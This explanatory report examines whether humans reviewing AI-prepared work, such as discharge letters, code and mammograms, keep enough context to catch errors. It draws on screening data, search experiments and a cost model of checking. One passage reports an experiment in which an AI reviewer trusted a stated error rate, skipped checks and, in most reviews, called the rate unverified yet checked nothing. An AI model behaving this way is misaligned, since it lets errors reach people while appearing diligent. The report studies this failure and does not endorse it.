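# Human Review of AI-Prepared Work: Do Reviewers Keep Enough Context to Catch Errors?

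## What a reviewer of AI work sees and what can be missing

In human review of AI-prepared work, an AI system produces a verdict, a draft or a proposed action, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Hospitals use it for letters and scans, employers for job applications, and programmers for code. It relies on the reviewer being able to tell good output from bad, which depends a good deal on how much of the case the reviewer can see.

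In an invented example, an AI drafts a hospital discharge letter for a doctor to sign. The patient is a 74-year-old man who came in with pneumonia, and the draft contains three errors. One sentence reads "his cough improved the antibiotics on Tuesday", which any reader will spot. The letter also gives his blood-pressure tablet as 10 mg a day, while his chart has 5 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the doctor has to check the chart to catch the error. The third error is an omission. The man took a blood thinner at home, the ward paused it for a procedure in his first week, and nobody restarted it. The letter should tell his family doctor to restart it but doesn't mention it, and today's medicine list doesn't include it either. The doctor signing the letter has to know the case from the beginning to notice that the drug is missing.

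Such letters, also called discharge summaries, condense days or weeks of care for whoever treats the patient next. In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the hospital physician April Liang says each letter takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, which explains the appeal of having AI do it. In England, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used a drafting tool since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). Minutes of an advisory meeting, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), describe how the AI writes a first draft of the narrative section and a clinician reviews, edits and finalises it before the letter goes to the patient and the family doctor. Clinicians still write the account of medication changes themselves, so the two medicine errors in the invented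 letter should not be attributed to that tool.

The doctor's signature is a review step, a point in a workflow where a person must approve, change or reject what an AI prepared before it takes effect. The letter is a fragment, the part of the case that the workflow shows the reviewer. A fragment can also be a summary, a marked region on a scan or a single proposed action. The source record is the full material of the case, which here consists of the chart, the admission notes, the test results and the note about the procedure. In other work it might be a recording or a code base.

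The garbled sentence and the wrong dose are errors of commission, meaning that the output contains something wrong. The missing blood thinner is an error of omission, meaning that the output leaves out something it should include. Stanford researchers used a similar division when they asked doctors to report inaccuracies, hallucinations (unsupported statements) and omissions in AI-written summaries. An omission can also make the sentences around it misleading. One summary described by Stanford University correctly recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Without that fact, a reader could easily think the tablets were the rest of the treatment.

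If the doctor in the example corrects the cough sentence and signs, she has caught one error in three. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. When one output contains several errors, a researcher can count each separately. Measuring the catch rate requires someone to know where the errors are, so experimenters often use planted errors, which they put into the material themselves.

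Reviewers can also make a wrongful override, which means rejecting or changing an output that was right. Suppose the draft lists an unusually small dose of a painkiller because the man's kidneys are weak, and the doctor "corrects" it to the usual amount. A reviewer who knows little about the case risks both wrongful overrides and missed errors, because without the relevant facts, how normal an output looks can be a poor guide to whether it is right.

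### Three ways to lose the context

Reviewers most obviously lose context when the workflow never shows them the source material. A doctor who must approve a letter without access to the patient's chart can't check the dose against the chart, however careful she is. This can happen unintentionally. Summaries leave things out by design, and an approver who sees only the summary can't check whether the right things were included, which is part of what needs review.

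More often, probably, the material is available but the reviewer doesn't open it. An earlier set of minutes, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), records a demonstration of the English tool in which the drafts included references to the clinical notes. A doctor can follow these to verify a sentence, but she may not do so at the end of a shift, with several patients waiting to go home. The chair of that meeting warned that people might cut corners. Researchers can observe this kind of loss fairly directly. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, measured how intensively people verified the system's output by the time they spent on each level of information, the clicks they made and the pages they visited. These are measures of effort, and someone who opens every page can still come to the wrong conclusion.

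One reason for leaving the record closed is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition in which the machine's cue serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, the doctor signs because she did not open the chart. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes people favouring the automated recommendation over their own judgement even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. That description also covers a doctor who opened the chart, saw 5 mg and trusted the letter anyway.

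Writers on automation bias also use the terms "omission" and "commission", but for the errors of the person using the machine. Lyell and colleagues call it an omission error when a user fails to notice a dangerous drug on a prescription because no alert appeared, and a commission error when a user leaves out a safe drug because of a false alert. If the terms described the resulting prescription instead, the labels would be reversed, because the dangerous drug is wrongly present and the safe drug is missing.

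A reviewer can also lack context because she did not do the work herself. A doctor who writes a discharge letter learns the case by going through the notes. When an AI writes the letter, or when a colleague looked after the patient until yesterday, the doctor who signs may never have learned the case. Liang told Stanford University that the AI summaries helped most with complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One summary drew attention to a patient's anaemia, and she said that the tool highlighted things she "wasn't fully aware of". A doctor who learns of a condition from the draft benefits, but she would have had little chance of noticing if the draft had left it out. Engineers describe a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who only monitor an automated system get fewer chances to understand it and perform worse when it fails.

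These losses need different fixes, so it matters which one has occurred. A link to the chart helps a doctor who had no access to it, but not one who doesn't open it. A doctor with more time might open the chart, but would still lack the knowledge that comes from two weeks with the patient. Reading the notes from the start might come close to replacing that knowledge. Reviewers also miss some errors for reasons unrelated to lost context. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

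### Substantive and nominal approval

Two hospitals could have identical review steps on paper and get very different protection from them. An approval is substantive if it stops wrong outputs much more often than right ones, and nominal if it lets nearly everything through. These definitions depend on what happens to the outputs, so a doctor can be sincere and sign every letter without the approval being substantive, even if a law may accept it as human involvement.

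Judging a reviewer requires knowing both how often she stops wrong drafts and how often she stops right ones. A doctor who sent back half of her letters at random would stop about half of the wrong ones and half of the right ones. Her approval would not be nominal, since she blocks many letters, but it would not be substantive either, because her decisions would not depend on which letters were wrong. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous. If nearly all the drafts are correct, a very good reviewer will approve nearly all of them, and her approval rate will look much like that of a colleague who signs without reading.

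Doctors' representatives told Digital Health News that they had been assured human sign-off would be the final step in using the English discharge tool, but remained concerned. At the April 2026 meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patient data in England, raised the risk that clinicians would scrutinise the drafts less as they got used to them. The programme team accepted this as a known risk. NHS England said it planned ongoing monitoring, audits of samples over time, and extra controls where review times or editing behaviour pointed to unsafe use. Review times and edits are sensible warning signs, since a doctor who approves a letter in four seconds has hardly reviewed it. But they cannot establish that a doctor checked the content, because a doctor can spend ten minutes improving a letter's style and leave the wrong dose in it. Audits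 are better evidence of this, provided the auditors check the letters against the source record.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in most office work nobody ever finds out. Breast screening is an exception. Women without symptoms have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and a trained reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Those tests usually show whether a recalled woman has cancer. If the reader does not recall a woman who has cancer, the cancer may well be found later, and the screening service can link it to the earlier decision.

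Two measures summarise such records. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. Both apply to any review step if "diseased" is replaced with "wrong". The catch rate is then the reviewer's sensitivity, and every wrongful override lowers the specificity. Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease or error the reviewer is looking for. It is low in breast screening, which finds a cancer in around 9 of every 1,000 women according to *Breast screening* (2024), England's official guidance on cancers that appear between screenings. Such low prevalence affects the arithmetic of any check.

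Long before AI, screening services also had a second person check the first person's work. In double reading, two people, or now a person and an AI, each assess the same images. Arbitration is a further human decision on a case, usually made because the two readers disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes English centres where a third reader arbitrated and others where a group reached a consensus. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to limit the number of recalls.

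Blinding hides the first reader's verdict from the second reader but leaves the images in full view. The English software displays the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion. In Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to look, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). The doctor with the discharge letter is in roughly the opposite position to a blinded reader, because the doctor sees the AI's finished answer on the screen and has to look elsewhere for the evidence.

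Later diagnosis is an imperfect measure of whether a reader missed a cancer. An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose between two scheduled screenings, after a normal result. Cooper and colleagues counted a miss whenever a woman was not recalled and had an interval cancer within three years. Yet about 80% of women with interval cancers have no visible cancer on the previous mammogram, according to *Breast screening*, and most readers would have detected the cancer in only about 7%. The count therefore overstates how many cancers readers miss. That should matter less in a comparison of two ways of reading, as long as cancers that can't be seen on the mammogram are equally common under both. Discharge letters have no comparable check. If the man in the example has a stroke in the spring, it is far from certain that anyone will trace it to a line missing from a letter written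 in the winter.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice or warnings while they are deciding, because researchers can build cases with a known answer. Lyell and colleagues consulted doctors and pharmacists to write prescribing scenarios, each with one medicine that the patient must not have and others that were clearly safe. They could then make the software's alerts right or wrong and score each decision. A limitation is that the patients were hypothetical.

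### Images, text and proposed actions

Findings from mammography may not apply to reviewing a letter, because the reviewer's job is different. A screening reader has the main evidence on the screen, usually two views of each breast, often with earlier images for comparison. An AI may add a score or a mark, but the reader can ignore it and do the whole task from the start. The reader also has a narrow question to answer, which is whether to recall the woman.

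With text, the evidence is outside the draft and usually much longer than it. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted letter properly has to find the source of each statement and then work out what the letter leaves out, but the draft doesn't show her where to look for omissions. Redoing the work would mean writing the letter herself, which the AI was supposed to save her from doing.

An action proposed by an AI, such as a prescription, a payment or a computer command, is short and quick to read. A reviewer can understand "Stop this medicine" in a second, but whether it is right depends on the patient's other medicines and conditions, which the instruction doesn't mention. The reviewer may still have a way to check close at hand. In the system that Lyell and colleagues built, each alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference, and participants were told to always double-check against it.

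Romeo and Conti use the term "verification complexity" for how hard it is to check that an automated system is working correctly, and they link greater complexity to a greater likelihood of undue trust. Direct comparisons of image, text and action review are hard to find, so any ranking of the three is partly guesswork. Length is a poor guide to difficulty, because a one-line action without sources can be harder to verify than a page of text with them.

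## What a check can catch in principle

Whether a review step improves an AI's output depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of drafts that are wrong when they reach the reviewer. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong drafts that she corrects. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of right drafts that she overrides. After the review, the AI's errors remain in e(1 − c) of all drafts, and the reviewer has added errors to (1 − e)w of them.

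Suppose that 5% of AI-drafted discharge letters contain an error, with at most one error per letter. The doctors who review them fix a third of the wrong letters and introduce an error into 1% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 letters, 50 start out wrong, and the doctors fix about 17 of these. They also introduce errors into about 10 of the 950 correct letters, so about 43 wrong letters go out, a seventh fewer than without review.

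Now suppose the AI improves until only 1% of its letters are wrong, while the doctors review them as before. Out of 1,000 letters, they fix about 3 of the 10 wrong ones and spoil about 10 of the 990 right ones. The hospital sends out about 17 wrong letters, compared with 10 if no one had reviewed them.

| Error rate | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Fixed | Missed | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
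|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 9.5 | 42.8 |
| 3% | 30 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 29.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 16.6 |

The reviewer breaks even when e = w/(w + c), which is about 2.9% here. These doctors are 33 times as likely to stop a wrong letter as a right one, so their approval is substantive under the definition given earlier. Below that error rate, though, their review still does net harm, because the right letters they spoil outnumber the wrong ones they catch.

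The table treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. A missing blood thinner can lead to a stroke, while a needless change to a painkiller may do little harm, and sending back a correct letter only delays it. If the average caught error would have done ten times as much harm as the average wrongful override, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.3%. So the table doesn't justify abolishing review, but a hospital that measures only c can't tell whether its reviewers are helping.

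### Why two checks do not multiply

Errors that one reviewer misses are probably harder than average to find, so a second reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them than of errors in general. If two reviewers each miss 20% of all errors, and the second is as good at finding the errors that the first one missed as at finding any others, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the second instead misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, both will miss 12%, three times as many.

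Psychologists have studied when repeated misses are independent by having people look for the letter T among many Ls. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed each participant every display twice. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If there are some targets that the person will always miss, the share should be higher. With white letters on a plain grey background, the share was close to the product. When the letters varied in contrast and appeared on a noisy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram, participants missed some targets repeatedly, especially the faint ones. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, used displays with one clear and one faint target. Participants missed the same target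 on both viewings in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

In both experiments, one person looked twice. Two people may have different weaknesses, so their misses might overlap less. Still, the formula that Li and colleagues derived helps interpret the 12% in the example. By that formula, neither reviewer can find about 11% of the errors, and each misses one in ten of the rest by chance. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the share that everyone misses from 12% to 11.2%, whereas three independent reviewers would all miss 0.8%.

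Extra reviewers therefore help catch errors missed through inattention, but they help much less with errors that nobody can see in the material provided. Two doctors who read only the letter will both accept the wrong blood-pressure dose. Giving one of them the chart would help more than adding a third doctor.

### What it takes to see an error

Some errors are visible in the fragment alone, like the garbled sentence about the cough. Two different doses for the same drug would be, too. The wrong blood-pressure dose looks fine until someone compares it with the source record. The missing blood thinner is even harder to catch, because the letter has no sentence about it for a doctor to check. She has to work out from the case what the letter should contain, which is a good part of the work of writing it.

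This sorting limits the share of errors a reviewer can catch. If 20% of errors are visible in the fragment, 50% require the source record and 30% require redoing the work, a doctor who reads only the letter can catch at most 20%, however careful she is. If she also checks the chart, she could catch up to 70%.

In law, *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that reviewing AI output cannot fulfil a lawyer's duty "even in principle". New York's court rules let judges require lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, and a lawyer's signature certifies that she has done so. She can find a fabricated citation or a misquoted source by checking a legal database. But if the draft leaves out a precedent that binds the court, nothing in the text points to the gap, and Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the research. This also matters in practice, as a New York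 judge has named filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions as a major fault of AI-generated work.

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, reach much the same view about medical records. Many clinical AI tools search the patient's record and pass the results to a language model, which writes the text. A fact can be left out because the search didn't find it or because the model didn't use it. Developers can link a false statement to the note it supposedly came from so that a clinician can check it, although few clinicians follow such links. An omission has no statement to link. Clinicians could catch omissions by reading the whole record, but that would use up the time the tool was meant to save. In an interview study that the lead author was still conducting, all eight clinicians so far had raised hallucinations as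 a concern, and none had given serious thought to omissions until the interviewer asked. The sample is small, but reviewers are unlikely to look for a kind of error they haven't thought of.

The argument holds for a reviewer who knows only what is in the output, but most reviewers know more. A lawyer with years of practice in the field will notice that the leading case is missing, and the doctor who paused the blood thinner may remember doing it. Even a doctor new to the patient can sometimes infer a gap. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat, so if the letter mentions one, she may wonder why the medicine list has no blood thinner. "Nothing in the output" is therefore a little too strong, though noticing such gaps depends on luck and experience.

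Checking against a list of expected items depends less on luck. Roberts and colleagues describe a way to evaluate AI-written text in which a person first writes down the separate facts, or "nuggets", that a perfect text would contain. An assessor then marks which of them appear. The method is for testing systems, but a reviewer could use a short version on each letter. One item might be that every medicine the patient took at home is listed as continued, stopped, or paused with a restart date. Comparing the medicines at admission with those at discharge would expose the missing blood thinner in a few minutes, without redoing the rest of the letter. However, a general list covers only the omissions that somebody foresaw, and a list tailored to the patient requires someone to go through the case without relying on the draft. The completed antibiotic course missing from the Stanford summary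 would probably not have been on a general list. Experiments with planted errors can measure how many omissions reviewers notice in practice.

Errors of commission can also be hard to check. Williams expects reviewers to struggle with misinterpretations as well as omissions. A brief can quote a judgment accurately and still misread it, and to catch that, a reviewer has to read the judgment and think it through again.

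### When errors are rare

The table above kept c and w fixed while the error rate fell, but real reviewers probably change their behaviour. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments in which people missed a much larger share of targets when the targets were rare, a pattern now known as the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

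Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence and one of around 50%. They separated two possible reasons for the extra misses. People might become worse at telling targets from other items, or they might demand more evidence before saying a target is there. The increase in the evidence people demanded was large and consistent, while the average change in their ability to tell targets apart was close to zero. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

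In a review step, c and w should therefore fall together as errors become rarer. This can reduce the number of wrong letters that go out. Suppose doctors at the hospital with the 1% error rate become more reluctant to intervene, so that w drops from 1% to 0.2%. On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, doctors with unchanged ability would then catch about 16% of wrong letters instead of 33%. But they would also wrongly override fewer correct letters, so about 10 wrong letters per 1,000 would go out, compared with nearly 17 before. The benefit disappears if missed errors are much more harmful than wrongful overrides, as they often are in medicine.

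Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked them after one in four displays whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, prevalence added little to the explanation of misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They don't claim that mind wandering is the whole cause, and they are right not to, because participants also made more false alarms when their minds wandered, whereas a shift towards demanding more evidence before reporting a target should produce fewer.

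The effect can be extreme for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Likewise, a reviewer who is good at spotting the AI's usual mistakes may be poor at spotting unusual ones, even if errors overall are fairly common.

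It is less clear how well these findings carry over from searching pictures to reading documents. The closest case is a study of identity checks, *When experience does not promote expertise*, in which security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. The effect depended on telling people after each decision whether they had been right, which is impossible at a real checkpoint because no one there already knows the answer. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that gave such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem in ordinary work.

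Without feedback, people can even drift the other way. In one experiment, participants began to call purplish dots blue after blue dots had become rare. A reviewer might similarly start treating harmless wording as an error, which would raise w. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on finding cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, low prevalence in that study made both groups more reluctant to report cancer cells when they received feedback, but produced no reliable shift when they didn't. Since reviewers of AI drafts seldom learn whether they were right, it would be unsafe to assume the full laboratory effect. Similar caution applies to studies in which radiologists reread screening exams from a set with far more cancers than usual.

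Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several plausible remedies that have failed, including forced delays before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display the searcher hasn't looked at yet. Having two people search has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. When they added 50 displays with known targets to 250 ordinary ones, 10% of which contained a target, people found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that this worked because targets seemed more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. By analogy, planting wrong doses in a doctor's queue of letters might help her catch other wrong doses but do little to help her notice missing medicines.

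### When it pays to stop looking

A reviewer who checks less as errors become rarer may also be using her time sensibly. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long someone should spend checking another person's draft. The model measures losses in minutes, and its example fits the letters well enough. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes 5 minutes of checking on average, and correcting it takes another 10. An error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later.

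The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute on average. Finding an error saves 590 minutes. The chance of finding one in the next minute is roughly a fifth of the chance that the draft still contains one, and it shrinks as she reads on without finding anything. She should stop when the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is already below that, she shouldn't check at all.

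With an error rate of 5%, the rational reviewer spends about 9 minutes on each letter and catches 83% of the errors. At 1% she spends about 50 seconds and catches 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of letters go out wrong. A more accurate AI therefore reduces review time but not the share of letters that go out wrong, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. A low catch rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless, since it may be the right response to a reliable tool.

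The answer depends heavily on how long the error takes to find. Suppose that finding an omission takes 30 minutes on average, because the doctor has to reconstruct the case. The threshold rises to 30/590, or about 5.1%. If 5% of letters had such an omission, a doctor who minimised total minutes would not look for any of them. A list of expected items lowers the threshold by shortening the search for omissions, and links to the source record do the same for wrong statements.

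Whether a reviewer checks also depends on who bears the consequences of a missed error. Often it is someone else, as when a family doctor has to sort out a wrong dose. If the hospital doctor bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, her own threshold for checking (again assuming the 5-minute search) is 10%, so at an error rate of 5% she signs without checking. Her approval would then be nominal, even though she understood the tool perfectly and acted reasonably given her share of the loss.

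Lijo's model assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough will eventually find any error, which isn't true of a doctor without access to the chart. It also omits cases where a reviewer overrides correct work, so it makes checking look better than it is. To use the model, someone has to express the harm of a possible stroke in minutes, which many people would refuse to do.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. A doctor who believes it is 0.5% when it is 5% won't check, which saves her about 9 minutes a letter. But once the time later lost to errors is included, the total is about 16 minutes worse than if she had known the true rate. Lijo calls the result of such over-trust "faster and worse". Too little trust also wastes time, but a tenfold mistake in that direction wastes much less.

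Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The AI checked short business briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and its instructions stated what each look-up and each missed error would cost. When told the true error rate, the AI checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every figure or none, whereas the theoretical model predicts that effort rises gradually. When Lijo told the AI that 3% of the briefs were wrong but 30% actually were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the AI was told the true rate. Warning the AI to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

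Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use finished in 26 minutes on average and got 60% of answers right, while those without AI took 38 minutes and got 84.5% right. The consultants using GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have known the risk but seen little at stake in an experiment. Lijo says the published data can't separate these explanations.

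Finding out whether a tool is good enough to leave unchecked requires auditing many drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

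## Breast screening: second readers who can see the first verdict

Screening services have recorded over a million second opinions on mammograms, along with what later happened to the women. A second reader who can see the first verdict is in a similar position to a reviewer of AI output.

### What a second reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screens in the south of the Netherlands in which the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, or one for every seven to eight extra recalls.

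The second readers' review was clearly substantive, and these numbers give a rough catch rate for it. Doctors later diagnosed 162 interval cancers among the screened women, and the service found six more cancers because the radiographers who took the images had raised concerns. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the first readers passed 250 women with cancer, and the second readers recalled 82 of them, or 33%. They also recalled 530 of the roughly 95,800 other women the first readers had passed, or about 0.6%.

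The first readers found 71% of all the cancers. The second readers found a much smaller share of the rest, as one would expect if those cancers were harder to see. But if about 80% of the interval cancers were invisible, as in England, the first readers caught about 84% of all visible cancers, and the second readers caught about 68% of the visible ones that the first readers had missed.

The 82 extra cancers may also matter less than their number suggests. Of these, 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Among the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found. Some cancers like these would never have harmed the woman. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports a similar pattern in English records of 805,206 women. The second reader alone detected 627 of the 7,055 cancers,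 and these were smaller and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes.

Coolen and colleagues also point out that radiologists might read differently if no second reader followed them. If having a second reader makes first readers less careful, the figure of 82 cancers overstates how many the service would miss without one.

### Seeing the first verdict

In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith called the repetition of an earlier reader's mistake an "alliterative error". According to Cooper and colleagues, Smith thought that radiologists read the previous opinion before forming their own and then tend to adopt it. A case report, *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, describes a round structure that was clearly visible on three successive chest X-rays but apparently dismissed as irrelevant by radiologists each time. The report attributes the first mistake to poor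 judgement and the next two to the influence of the earlier reports. That is plausible, but a single case can't rule out that the radiologists misjudged the structure independently each time.

Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first verdict with those who couldn't, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The screening software recorded whether the second reader was blinded to the first verdict. Second readers nearly always saw it at 23 centres and almost never did at 14, while the other six had a mixture. About 34% of the women had a blinded second reader. Those readers could still have looked up the first opinion in the paper notes, but Cooper and colleagues think few had the time.

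Their main model estimates the probability that the second reader recalls a woman. It includes the first reader's verdict, whether the second reader was blinded, the woman's age and whether this was her first screen. It also allows for some readers and centres being more inclined to recall than others. An interaction term lets blinding have one effect after a recall and a different one after a "no recall". For a woman of average age at her first screen, the model gives these probabilities:

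| First reader's verdict | Second reader recalls, verdict visible | Second reader recalls, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers were about five percentage points more likely to recall a woman if they could see that a colleague had recalled her. Seeing that a colleague had not recalled her made no difference.

One possible reason is that the second reader learns very little from a "no recall" verdict. According to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, first readers pass about nine in ten women even at a first screen, so a blinded reader already expects "no recall". A recall is unusual and may prompt her to look for whatever her colleague saw. She may also be reluctant to overrule it in case she dismisses a cancer. Cooper and colleagues had no data on how the readers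 used the first verdict, so these explanations are guesses.

Nearly all the women whom first readers pass are healthy, so an effect on the few who have cancer might not show in the second row of the table. The counts that Cooper and colleagues published make such a hidden effect unlikely. Only the second reader picked up 289 of the detected cancers with blinding and 584 without, or 0.76 and 0.79 per 1,000 women screened. These counts are all detected cancers minus those that first readers had recalled.

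In the same counts, second readers who could see the first reader's verdict challenged fewer false alarms and slightly fewer correct recalls. When a first reader had recalled a woman and the service found no cancer, blinded second readers disagreed with the recall 45% of the time, and unblinded ones 38%. When the service did find cancer, blinded readers disagreed with 4.2% of the recalls and unblinded readers with 3.2%. These last two figures are probably a little low, because they leave out any cancers that arbitration dismissed.

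### From copied verdicts to outcomes

England's *Arbitration guidance* calls arbitration the gold standard for disagreements between readers. But when both readers want a recall, many centres call the woman back without looking at her images again. A second reader who copies a mistaken recall can therefore prevent the arbitration that might have corrected it.

After arbitration, services recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the reader wasn't, a difference of two women per 1,000. The share of recalled women who had cancer (the positive predictive value) was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Screening detected cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without, a difference that could easily be chance, and sensitivity was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%. Blinding seems to have reduced recalls of healthy women without measurably affecting the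 number of cancers found.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that differences between centres may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers worked blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although first readers have no earlier verdict to copy. The gap among second readers was 0.45 percentage points, so copying might explain less than half of it. The blinded centres may have had more experienced readers or served different populations. First readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict.

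In the six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading, blinding was still associated with 12% lower odds of recall. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, although these centres did not assign blinding at random. Such differences would also make the asymmetry in the table hard to explain. If readers at the unblinded centres had been more inclined to recall women, their second readers should also have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had passed.

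### Why the Dutch results look different

In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014), a Dutch screening programme alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, over 87,487 screens. This is a stronger design because it largely removes the problem of comparing different centres. Sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without. Per 1,000 women, blinding would lead to 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but also 4.4 more recalls.

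Some of those recalls led to needless biopsies. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, looked at women from the same programme whose tests found no cancer. Among these women, blinding raised the rate of ultrasound-guided needle biopsies from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and the rate of X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9.

So blinding was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. The most likely explanation is that the Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Under that rule, copying the first reader's recall has no effect, and the second reading matters only for women whom the first reader passed.

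The Dutch team later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements retrospectively. Cooper and colleagues report the projected results, which appear here beside those of the original comparison:

| Dutch arrangement | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reader can recall, second blinded | 3.3% | 83% | 22% |
| Either reader can recall, second unblinded | 2.8% | 76% | 23% |
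| Third reader settles disagreements, second blinded | 2.2% | 76% | 31% |
| Third reader settles disagreements, second unblinded | 2.3% | 73% | 28% |

With arbitration, blinding no longer raises the recall rate, and it gives a higher predictive value, as in England. The third radiologist's decisions affected no patients, so real arbitration might have gone differently. Arbitration also lowers the projected sensitivity under blinding from 83% to 76%, so it would probably have dismissed some cancers that the second reader caught. A narrower rule might avoid this loss. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion findings lowered the recall rate but not sensitivity.

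However, arbitration doesn't fully explain why the Dutch and English results differ. If Dutch first readers behaved the same way in blinded and non-blinded months, the extra recalls under blinding must have involved women the first reader had decided not to recall. Seeing a "no recall" verdict apparently made Dutch second readers less likely to recall a woman, but it had no visible effect on English ones.

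The rules might explain that too. A Dutch reader who disagreed with a colleague's "no recall" sent the woman to hospital on their opinion alone. An English reader in the same position only asked for a further opinion. Disagreeing is probably easier when someone else will make the final decision, but none of these studies tested that.

### Whose verdict it is

Second readers may also give more weight to some colleagues than to others. De Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 Scottish cases read by 11 people in 81 pairings. Agreement between paired readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

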